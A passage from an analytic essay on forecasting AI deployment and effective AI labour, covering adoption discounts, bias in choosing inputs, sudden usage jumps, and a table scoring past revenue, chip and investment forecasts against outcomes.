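A constant discount may be too pessimistic, because better AI can make deployment easier. It can connect old software, check more of its own work and need less help. If the total discount falls from 100 to 10 over two years while capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, effective labour grows more than tenfold a year. A forecaster who kept the discount at 100 would have an estimate ten times too low by the end of the two years. Forecasters should therefore state the date to which each discount applies. A laboratory might expect agents to need less supervision next year, whereas a law that requires a doctor's signature could stay in force for a decade.

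Forecasters can also easily choose discounts that produce the answer they prefer. Five discounts of one half together remove 97 per cent of the workforce, even though each looks modest. A forecaster who wants a larger number can leave out two of them. The best protection is to set the range for each discount before calculating the result, and to publish the figures with and without the discounts.

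The AI Futures Project follows part of this advice. Its forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing their inputs, and disclosed that Lifland had seen the output of a simplified model before setting some of his. They also publish their personal adjustments separately, so readers can remove any they disagree with. In the December 2025 version of the model, Lifland's inputs gave a median of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data.

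More seriously, low use today may come just before a sudden increase. In the worked example, the company could raise the running count from 1.5 million to 9 million without adding chips, by giving research agents 45 per cent of its inference computing power and keeping them busy all the time. Customers could also quickly increase their use if a new model became reliable enough that they no longer had to check everything.

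AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) quotes a September 2025 report that use of Claude Code, a coding agent, had grown more than tenfold in three months. A forecaster who measured adoption in June and assumed it would stay constant would have been far too low by autumn. General-purpose assistants that could order food or book travel struggled to attract users in the same period, so a jump in one product doesn't justify expecting a jump in all of them. But the possibility of a jump is a good reason to give the hardware ceiling alongside the discounted figure, because the ceiling limits how large a jump could be.

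### How past forecasts did

Few deployment forecasts are old enough to score, and most of those are about money or chips rather than working agents. In the survey that Epoch AI examined, the median participant expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined revenue of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave participants an outdated starting figure. But many participants also expected revenue to only double or triple in a year, and it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

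The same participants did better on several forecasts of capability. Their median forecast for the best score on RE-Bench was 1.1, and the actual figure was 1.13. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, they expected 40 per cent and the result was 40.7. They did worse on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model reached 82. Their median forecast was that 2 per cent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. So people who expected rapid progress in AI underestimated how much customers would pay for it and expected more public worry than there was.

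The AI 2027 scenario has a similar record. The AI Futures Project judged that overall progress in 2025 was at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but that revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast. One of the graders later wrote in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead. The table includes some of the earlier forecasts that can now be checked.

| Forecast | Predicted | Outcome |
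|---|---|---|
| Survey participants: revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion a year | $30.4 billion |
| AI Futures Project: leading company's revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion a year | About $20 billion |
| AI Futures Project: leading company's revenue, 2026 | $55 billion a year | $68 billion (Anthropic, third quarter) |
| AI 2027: leading company's chips, end of 2025 | 1.6 million H100-equivalents | 1.74 million |
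| Davidson: copies of GPT-5 at 10 tokens a second | 3 million | Enough tokens for 22 million |
| GATE: investment in AI, 2025 | $25 trillion | Under $1 trillion |

Five of the six outcomes were higher than predicted, and the sixth was less than 4% of the prediction. GATE's figure is the amount its planner would have chosen to invest, with few of the obstacles that real companies face. The more accurate forecasts mostly extended recent trends in revenue or chip supply. Six forecasts are too few to give a standard correction, and most covered only a year or two.

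Revenue is also an imperfect measure of deployment. Customers may pay for agents that accomplish little, which would be consistent with many executives' reports of no effect on productivity. When prices fall, revenue can understate how much more work AI is doing.

A forecast that starts from a count of chips needs a deduction for slow adoption, because the count doesn't reflect the passwords, approvals and reorganisations that slow customers down. A trend in revenue or usage already reflects these delays, so a forecaster who extends the trend and then deducts for slow adoption counts them twice. In 2025, that would have further lowered estimates that were already too low.
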